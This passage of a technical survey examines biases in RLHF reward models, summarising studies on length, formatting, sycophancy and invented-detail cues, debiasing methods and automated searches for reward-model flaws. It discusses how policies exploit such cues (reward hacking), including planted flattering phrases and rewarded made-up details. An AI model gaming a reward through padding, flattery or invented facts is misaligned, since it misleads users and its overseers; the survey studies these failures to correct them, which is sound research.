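- **The cue accompanies something that improves the answer.** A longer explanation often includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. Ideally the reward model would reward the step and ignore the extra words. If it can't recognise the step, ignoring length will make it less accurate.
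- **The cue sways raters against their considered judgement.** A rater in a hurry may take length as a sign of expertise and choose an answer that they would reject after checking it. Whether the reward model should copy that choice is disputed.
- **The link is an accident of data collection.** Developers might produce the worse answer in each pair with a prompt that also happens to make it shorter. They should remove this link, because it won't hold for other answers.

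Preference data alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, and it wins 62% of the time. A reward model can fit these choices by giving half a point for length and nothing for completeness, or the other way round. Both versions assign the same probability to every recorded choice. But if an answer is padded, so that it is longer without being more complete, the first version gives it a 62% chance of winning and the second gives it 50%.

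A developer could test whether raters prefer length or completeness by collecting pairs of answers in which the two vary separately. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this kind of deliberate variation because developers often collect whatever prompts users write and whatever answers models give. But these pairs wouldn't show whether raters who chose padding liked it or were swayed by it, since the vote is the same either way. To find out, the developer would need a second measurement, such as asking the raters again after they have checked the facts.

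### How strongly does length predict preference?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the link between length and preference in three datasets, each with a different kind of label. They trained a reward model on each dataset and correlated its scores with length across eight answers to the same prompt. They then repeated the training on balanced data, which they made by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length.

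| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical forum | Prompts designed to produce a better and a worse answer |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

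On WebGPT, length predicted the human choice only slightly better than chance, but it strongly predicted the reward. The reward models had trouble learning from most pairs. When they were confidently right, the longer answer had usually won, and when they were confidently wrong, it had usually lost. Length may have been the easiest pattern to learn. Balancing the WebGPT data removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance.

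The team then trained language models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Automated judges preferred these models' answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. For models trained with the learned reward models, the figures were 58% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length themselves, so these results don't show that people would have been equally satisfied. They also don't show that length is worthless, and Singhal and colleagues accept that it may be legitimate to reward length when it reflects more informative answers.

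The strength of the link between length and preference varies between datasets. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), an answer about 2.7 times as long as the alternative won 13.9 percentage points more often. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fits a statistical model to 115,396 votes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers, to separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. A language model scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. With accuracy and style held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, and up to 66% for some kinds of prompt. An answer scored 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The average user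 would therefore slightly prefer the less accurate of these two answers if it were one standard deviation longer.

Users' tastes also seem to differ. The average user liked long answers, tables and emoji, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% prefer shorter answers, 42% would rather not have tables and 46% dislike emoji. Some of this variation may come from the same person wanting different things at different times. Either way, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't satisfy everyone.

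### Is it the length or the information?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the information that comes with length. They split an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

*Desirability* covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of content, estimated with a measure of entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

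One test of this used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Repeating an answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written with a request for more detail won more often than the originals, while those written with a request for brevity won less often.

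These results are evidence against a simple preference for more words. But an answer repeated three times is obviously defective, so the test is weak evidence about fluent padding. In one of their examples, GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer to a simple question, while people chose the short one. Entropy also measures the amount of content, some of which the reader may not need.

Human raters preferred GPT-4's detailed answers over a standard reference answer 61.6% of the time, and its concise answers only 10.8% of the time. When the reference was similar in length, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%, so the gap shrank by about half. Hu and colleagues consider the matched comparison fairer. However, if longer answers win because they contain useful information, matching the lengths also removes a real advantage.

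Length and useful content don't always go together. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that concrete elaboration by an AI tutor was associated with better understanding in the student's next turn, even after accounting for length, while greater length was associated with worse understanding. The study didn't vary length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling. Still, one would expect this pattern if length accompanies useful content but doesn't itself help.

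### How little data it takes to create a format bias

People in ordinary preference data favour formatted answers, though not overwhelmingly. In about 50,000 human votes from Arena, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found lists in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. In another training set, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

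Zhang and colleagues then tested how many biased pairs it takes to change a reward model. They started with a set of about 71,600 pairs and removed every example that contained the format in question. Next they added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format, always marking the formatted answer as preferred. They tested the trained reward models on 200 new pairs of the same kind:

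| Biased pairs added | Bold answer scores higher | List answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

These few pairs probably had such a large effect because only the format could explain the preference in them. Pairs this clean are rare in ordinary data, so 500 ordinary votes for lists would probably have a smaller effect. But many preference datasets combine several sources, and a quirk in one small source could create a bias that most raters don't share.

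### What reward models memorise about their data

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports signs that reward models also pick up how a dataset was put together. The study used two human preference datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people chose among answers from a single model.

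For each collection, the team trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of them and held out from the other five. All of a person's pairs stayed together, so a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another. The memorisation score for a pair is

average P(recorded choice) when trained on the pair − average P(recorded choice) when the pair was held out.

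If the 20 reward models that saw a pair give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9, and the other five give it 0.3, the score is 0.6. A high score means the reward models couldn't predict the choice from the rest of the data and had to learn it individually. The team then measured 84 features of the answers, such as length, politeness and whether the answer refused the request. They fitted another model to find which of these features, along with information about the users and the answering models, predicted the scores.

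On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote the answer. The reward models never saw the answering models' names, but each model has a recognisable style. When a favoured model's answer lost, the reward models did much worse on that pair if they had not trained on it. They had apparently learned to favour certain models' styles and memorised the exceptions.

This may not be an accident, because people favoured much the same models (the rank correlation between average human and reward-model scores was 0.81–0.85), so a model's style may accompany real quality. Relying on style still causes scoring errors when a usually good model gives a bad answer, and the learned ranking may not apply to models outside the original 21.

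On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or topics, but almost everyone in the group had joined in the dataset's second wave of recruitment, which was designed to reach less educated people. They therefore concluded that the reward models were memorising an artefact of recruitment.

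Another explanation is that these people have different tastes. If so, the reward models should learn their preferences better, and treating the difference as a nuisance would make the models less representative. Education and recruitment wave coincide too closely in this dataset to separate the two explanations.

On held-out pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorise many of the cases where a shorter answer or a refusal won. In the PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation scores, the preferred answer was often brief, sometimes a single word.

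After training on pairs with a clear favourite, the reward models fitted them especially well, but they did little better on such pairs when they were held out, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that memorisation would be more useful for close, difficult comparisons. On PRISM, part of this effect may come from the training objective, which pushed the models towards larger score gaps when the rater's preference was stronger.

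All of these results are associations. Nobody edited an answer to sound like a different model and measured how the reward changed. The held-out averages also come from only five reward models each. The team trained for three passes over the data, which probably increased memorisation. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass (on PRISM, at 65% before falling to 63%). The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a check on PRISM with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

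### Should a reward model copy raters' tastes?

One view is that a reward model should reproduce raters' choices. Raters know what they like, and a developer who removes their preference for long or formatted answers may just be replacing it with another preference.

Some of these tastes seem to be real. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that PRISM raters who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Length and formatting were associated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities the PRISM survey had asked about. Raters may judge how informative an answer is partly by its length, so this association doesn't mean they were fooled.

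Overall preferences can also capture quality that is hard to put into rules. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers matched the intended order 66.9% of the time when they chose the better of two pieces, but 54.2% of the time when they scored each piece against a detailed list of criteria.

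The other position is that a reward model should reproduce considered judgement, meaning what raters would choose with enough time and information. The case for this is strongest where a bad answer can do harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety.

Raters' first choices may also be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their choices will shape a model, and argues that preference labels are better treated as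 survey measurements.

But someone has to decide which judgements count as considered. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgement, providing evidence, and having authority of their own. It gives OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of the first, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' judgements. Raters' taste for lists, if the developers don't share it, is an error when raters only extend the developers' judgement, but not when they have authority of their own.

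In practice, the two positions agree on much of what to remove. Neither justifies keeping a cue that is an accident of data collection, or applying the same length penalty to bedtime stories and yes-or-no questions. Even a real preference for length or style can cause problems once a policy trains on it, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changing the format is easier than improving the content. The policy can take the preference further than raters intended, for example by writing 3,000 words when they only preferred 300 to 200.

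People disagree mainly about answers that raters choose at first but would reject on reflection. For medical advice, the raters' considered judgement should count for more, because patients want treatment that works more than they want an answer that looks thorough. But there seems to be no standard for a birthday message beyond what the reader likes.

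## Do reward models trained on debiased data ignore the cue?

Developers have adapted most of the methods for classifiers to reward models. A reward model that ignores a cue gives an answer the same score with or without it, a property called counterfactual invariance. Most corrections reduce a reward model's reliance on a cue but don't clearly eliminate that reliance. Eliminating it can also be the wrong goal when people have good reasons to like the cue.

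### Order needs no debiasing

A standard reward model takes a prompt and one answer as input. It can't favour the first of two answers, because their order is not part of that input. The architecture makes the model invariant to order, however biased the training data are.

Some reward models instead read both answers together and output the probability that answer A is better. These *pairwise* models are often more accurate, but they can learn to favour whichever answer comes first. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a pairwise model with the answers swapped at random, so that position no longer predicted the winner. Averaging the model's outputs over both orders guarantees that order has no effect on the result. If A gets a 70% chance when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 65% whichever order the developer uses.

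No such average exists for length, because no edit changes length alone.

### Weakening the link with length

The simplest correction is length balancing, which discards pairs until length no longer predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues found that few of the methods they tried reduced the correlation with length while keeping accuracy high.

A reward model can still learn to use length from data balanced for length. Suppose half the prompts ask for stories, where the longer answer wins 80% of the time, and half ask for facts, where the shorter answer wins 80% of the time by similar margins. Longer answers win half of all pairs, so balancing the data by discarding pairs would remove none. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt will predict raters' choices better if it uses length, and it should use length if raters have good reasons for both preferences.

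A developer can keep all the data and penalise the link instead. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, called the result a causal reward model. They sort answers into bins by the value of the cue, such as short, medium and long, and minimise

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

summing over all pairs of bins. This is the marginal penalty of Veitch and colleagues, applied to rewards. It needs no edited pairs, which is its main attraction for a cue like length.

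As with classifiers, the penalty can apply to a model that already ignores the cue. Suppose half of the long answers about changing a tyre mention the handbrake, but only a fifth of the short ones do. A reward model that checks only for the handbrake gives long answers higher scores on average, so the penalty discourages it from checking for the handbrake.

Wang and colleagues tested four cues: length, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), the topic of a review, and demographic details. For sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in the preferred answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and a conditional version, which compares scores separately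 among chosen and among rejected answers, reduced it to 19.8%.

The conditional penalty was not always better than the marginal one. In one test, policies classified film reviews after training on data in which every positive review involved a particular topic, such as music. On reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 57.6% with the conditional penalty, 73.9% with no penalty and 88.0% with the marginal penalty. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to later work.

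*ODIN* (2024) separates length inside the reward model. The model has two *heads*, final layers that each turn the same features into a number. Training fits the sum of a quality score and a length score to the recorded preferences, and adds the penalty

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length),

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads perpendicular. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

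The correlation between the quality score and length fell almost to zero (−0.03). Accuracy on held-out pairs, 66% of which had a longer preferred answer, changed as follows:

| | Standard reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Longer answer preferred | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Shorter answer preferred | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The corrected model was still wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter answer. Longer answers may have had better content, in which case a model that ignored length would show a gap too. But each batch mixes answers to different prompts, so scores could be uncorrelated with length across a batch even if the longer answer to any one prompt still tended to score higher. These figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

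Training on edited pairs is another way to address length bias. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) trained reward models on generated pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The methods so far require someone to name the cue. *RRM* instead relies on a general difference between quality and style. An answer's helpfulness depends on the prompt, but its length, bold type and stock phrases are the same whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues call these context-free properties *artifacts*.

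The method adds pairs that mix answers from different prompts:

- If one answer was written for the prompt and the other was not, the one written for it wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Liu and colleagues added training pairs that reuse answers from other prompts. For example, if people preferred a long, formatted answer about tyres to a short, plain one, the same two answers are labelled a tie under a request for a poem, so length and formatting make no difference in that pair. In other pairs, the short answer about tyres is preferred to a long answer about something else. Combining each prompt's own two answers with four from two other prompts gives 15 pairs, 14 of them new. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept those where a first reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000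 pairs to 2.4 million.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding. The tie rule may also discard useful information, because some aspects of quality don't depend on the prompt. For example, the rule treats a correct calculation and an incorrect one as tied if neither answers the question.

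To test the method on a cue it had no information about, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to some at random and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained with mixed pairs picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did.

Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove any effect of artifacts on the preference. But a flexible network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic, and still use it when both are on topic, as they are in normal use. Some cues also depend on the prompt. For example, an answer that agrees with the user's opinion no longer does so when it is paired with an unrelated prompt.

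### Editing the quality of an answer

Label-flipping edits to film reviews can balance cues that nobody has named. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, applied a similar idea to preference pairs in a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the new pair.
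3. The method puts both original and rewritten pairs under unrelated prompts and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For a tie between answers whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

−½ × [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

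The ties matter because better answers are often longer. If a rewrite adds a missing step, the new pair also trains the reward model to prefer longer answers. Presenting the same two answers as a tie under an unrelated prompt counteracts this, although the objection to *RRM* applies here too. In the experiments, every version with ties was more robust than one that used only the rewritten pairs.

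A standard reward model based on Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 79.1% on RewardBench without new pairs, 83.5% with *RRM* and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over *RRM* came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested pairwise models on 23 changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. Crome was trained without information about these changes, and it was more accurate than *RRM* on 21 of them. But Crome was also more accurate on unchanged answers. Relative to each model's accuracy on unchanged answers, the changes reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and *RRM*'s by 21.5%, so the gain in robustness itself was small.

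### Separating features without naming the cue

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) also avoids naming a cue. Its method, CausalRM, compresses the reward model's features into two sets of numbers, z_c and z_nc. The reward depends only on z_c, which should contain what matters to the rater, and z_nc should contain everything else. One part of the network reconstructs the original features from both sets, so that both must carry information. Another part is trained to predict the preference from z_nc, while the network learns to make that prediction fail.

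They tested CausalRM with the same opening phrase as Liu and colleagues, adding it to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared in a random 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. On these pairs, the standard reward model had 59.2% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.6%.

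The team also tested how length affected the scores of solutions to maths problems. The other reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, while CausalRM's average score barely changed with length. Its accuracy on new pairs from the training datasets was about two points higher than the standard model's on both maths and dialogue, although it fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on one set of harder maths problems.

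These results are hard to explain from the training objective. A phrase that appears in 80% of winning answers predicts the preference, so the objective favours putting it in z_c and keeping it out of z_nc. Lin and colleagues showed, using colours and shapes, that data alone can't identify which of two predictive features is stable. Something else must be helping CausalRM, perhaps the limit on how much information z_c can hold, and a developer can't assume that it will work equally well for other cues.

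### Five cues compared with human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how reward models and people respond to the same cues. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones. For each cue they used 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each:

1. GPT-4o wrote an answer.
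2. It rewrote the answer to add the cue.
3. It rewrote that version to take the cue out again.

The comparison is between the last two versions, which have both gone through the rewriter, so side effects of rewriting should affect them about equally. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four of the cues, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions were about language-processing research.

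Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The instruction for producing the longer versions was to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so the added text was mostly padding. People could therefore prefer the shorter versions here and still like long, informative answers.

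Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each cue with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's preferences and −0.12 for people's, so the reward model tended to prefer answers with more of a cue and people had a slight preference against them. The training data may be part of the cause. For example, when only one of two answers in the Skywork data contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the jargon version only about 21% of the time.

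To correct the reward models, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

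| Cue | Choice of the version with the cue | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

After fine-tuning, the reward models' disagreement with human judgement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and structured answers about as often, so reducing these choices moved the models away from human judgement.

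That explanation fits the averages, but the intervals for both rises include zero. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The human votes on length and sycophancy were also inconsistent. On a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. The comparison is rough because raters could also vote for a tie, but the majority vote on any one of these pairs is weak evidence of what people prefer.

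### Pairs that teach dislike

In the added pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the answer with the cue always loses. This teaches a reward model to dislike the cue, which is different from ignoring it. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point before the edit, and the cue adds c points to the other answer. The loss on the pair is then

−log sigmoid(1 − c).

The loss is 0.31 when c, the cue's effect on the reward, is 0, and it falls to 0.13 when c is −1 and 0.05 when c is −2. It keeps falling as the penalty on the cue grows, so these pairs don't keep c at 0. If an answer and a copy of it with the cue added were labelled a tie, the loss on that pair would be lowest at exactly c = 0. Adding the cue equally often to preferred and rejected answers would also remove the incentive to penalise it.

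Training against a cue can still help when a reward model starts out favouring it, because a short round of training may bring the model's preference close to the right level. After the team fine-tuned on length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models chose the jargon version about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate. They chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% but still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The outcome depends on the model's initial preference and how long it was trained. Some released reward models seem to have been overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that models trained on data curated against verbosity can prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones.

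### The cost when length matters

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured what it costs to remove length from a reward model's judgement. They trained reward models on WebGPT with length balancing and with the two heads of *ODIN*, then compared them with an adaptive method of their own. They report the failure rate, the share of pairs where the reward model picks the wrong answer, separately for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs:

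| | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Two heads | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing corrections lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and more than doubled failures on the length-sensitive pairs. Bu and colleagues conclude that the corrections suppress a legitimate preference for longer answers.

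A pair counts as length-neutral if the preferred answer was the shorter one, and as length-sensitive otherwise. Despite the group names, nobody judged which prompts call for a long answer. A reward model that always picks the longer answer makes almost no errors on length-sensitive pairs, while one that picks at random fails on half of them. Reducing reliance on length therefore tends to raise failures on length-sensitive pairs and lower them on length-neutral pairs, whether or not length mattered to the raters, so some of the increase is automatic. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that debiasing made the reward model worse, although part of the fall could be lost agreement with raters whom length had swayed.

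The adaptive method keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. If w is near 1 for a bedtime story and near 0 for a yes-or-no question, length counts for the story and not for the question. This adds less than 1% to the time needed to score an answer. On questions from four online forums, including ones on cooking and legal advice, the method's reliance on length followed human ratings more closely than that of the standard model or *ODIN*.

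The method was more accurate than both existing corrections in every test, but sometimes less accurate than the standard reward model. It scored higher than the standard model on a second dataset (65.1% against 63.4%), but lower on a third (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%). The weight w comes from the same votes as everything else, so if raters tend to mistake length for expertise in legal advice, the reward model will learn to reward length there.

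### Which methods cover cues that nobody named?

The methods differ most in what a developer has to know before training:

| Method | Needed in advance | Tested on a cue it had no information about? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer alone | That order shouldn't count | No, covers order only |
| Length balancing | The cue and its value for every answer | No |
| Penalty on dependence (Wang and colleagues) | The cue and its value for every answer | No |
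| Separate heads (*ODIN*) | The cue and its value for every answer | No |
| Adaptive length (Bu and colleagues) | The cue and its value for every answer | No |
| Cue added to rejected answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The cue and a way to add it | No |
| Answers from other prompts (Liu and colleagues) | Which prompt each answer belongs to | Yes, a planted phrase |
| Edited quality and ties (Srivastava and colleagues) | What makes an answer good | Yes, 23 changes to the text |
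| Separated features (Yang and colleagues) | Nothing about the cue | Yes, length and a planted phrase |

Recent work still often starts from a list of cues. *BiasReducer* (2026), an adaptive method, covers attributes including length, formatting, emoji and sycophancy. A short list leaves other cues for a policy to exploit, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) predicts that correcting for length will interact most with sycophancy and expressed confidence.

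The tests on unnamed cues are encouraging but narrow. Both planted-phrase tests used the same opening words, which Liu and colleagues had given as an example of the artifacts their method should remove. The 23 changes to the text are more varied, but they test whether a reward model is robust to altered answers, not whether it ignores a feature that was associated with winning answers in its training data. Length in the maths solutions is the only cue in these tests that occurred naturally in real preference data.

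A method that doesn't specify the cue also can't keep it where it is useful. A score that doesn't change with length is probably right for maths, where a correct proof can be short or long, but it would be wrong for bedtime stories. To make an exception for stories, a developer would first have to specify length as the cue.

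## Can biases be found and removed in a finished reward model?

Developers often use a reward model that someone else trained, so it is too late to rebalance the preference data or add edited pairs. They can still test the model for cues it wrongly rewards, and several repairs need no retraining. Testing a reward model is in some ways easier than testing an image classifier, because a language model can add almost any cue to a written answer, and developers can then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions.

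### A search for unwanted preferences

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search. For each cue A they compare pairs of nearly identical answers, one with the cue and one without, and compute two numbers:

- R(A) is the average of r(answer with the cue) − r(answer without it).
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with the cue.

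The cue counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it and the judge doesn't. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of human raters.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as Python debugging or ideas for TikTok videos:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and lists features that seem to go with a high reward. Its instructions don't mention reward models, so that it won't just recite well-known biases.
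2. A language model rewrites answers to add each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model and the judge compare the versions, and the search keeps the cues with the best combinations of high R and low J.
4. A language model proposes four variations of each surviving cue, and the search returns to step 2. The main runs had five rounds.
5. Three rewriting models from different companies make new pairs for new prompts. A cue survives if both the reward model's liking and the judge's dislike are statistically significant. The researchers then remove duplicates and any cue that people wouldn't find undesirable.

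Wang and colleagues applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 passed a final test on unseen prompts. The candidates included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" and claiming to learn continuously from conversations.

The most surprising candidate was triple spaces between words, which came up for questions about the assistant's political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, and the search worked its way from there:

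| Cue | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model also favoured triple spaces on most other conversational topics that call for plain text, though not on all of them.

A more worrying bias came to light through another candidate from the search, which was that the reward model might give higher rewards to uncited quotations from named officials when the question was about a made-up event. The researchers then tested a broader cue that they came up with themselves, specific invented details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size means a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge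 preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time. The search had found only a special case of this bias, so someone still has to read the pairs and work out what the reward model is responding to.

### What does the search miss?

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of the search with three planted cues: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward of every answer with the cue, then added random noise. The language model could still propose the right cue when the noise was large compared with the bonus. It did much worse when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers contained the cue. The success rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, but this step can't find a cue that never appears in the samples.

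Later rounds can partly make up for this. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, and the search found that cue only by varying another one. In a comparison of three versions of the search that each tested 320 candidates, the one with five rounds did best and the one that proposed all its candidates at once did worst, although each ran only once.

The judge also limits the search. If it shares a bias with the reward model, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the cue, however much people dislike it. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly shares human values. That seems right for triple spaces but less so for matters of taste. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that users who want support for a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which some people would call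 good advice.

The search also excludes some cues by design. The rewriting models were told to keep an answer's length and content roughly the same, so the search could hardly have found a length bias. It has so far covered only one reward model, using prompts written by a language model.

### Auditing the preference data first

A developer who still has the preference data can search it for cues before training. One tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for something a person can recognise. In work from 2025, Movva and others learned readable descriptions of preference data, and Wang and colleagues point to that work as a complement to their own search.

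If such an audit shows, for example, that answers with jargon win more often than others, jargon becomes a known cue. The developer can then decide whether it should influence the reward and design it out if not. Bharadwaj and colleagues did a small audit of this kind when they counted how often annotators had chosen the answer with jargon.

An audit of the training data can't show what a reward model will learn. Raters in the WebGPT data only slightly favoured longer answers, yet length strongly predicted the scores of the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on those raters' choices. An audit would have listed length as a weak cue and would probably have missed triple spaces, unless answers with odd spacing were common in the data. Developers need to test the finished model even after a careful audit.

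### A game of finding hidden biases

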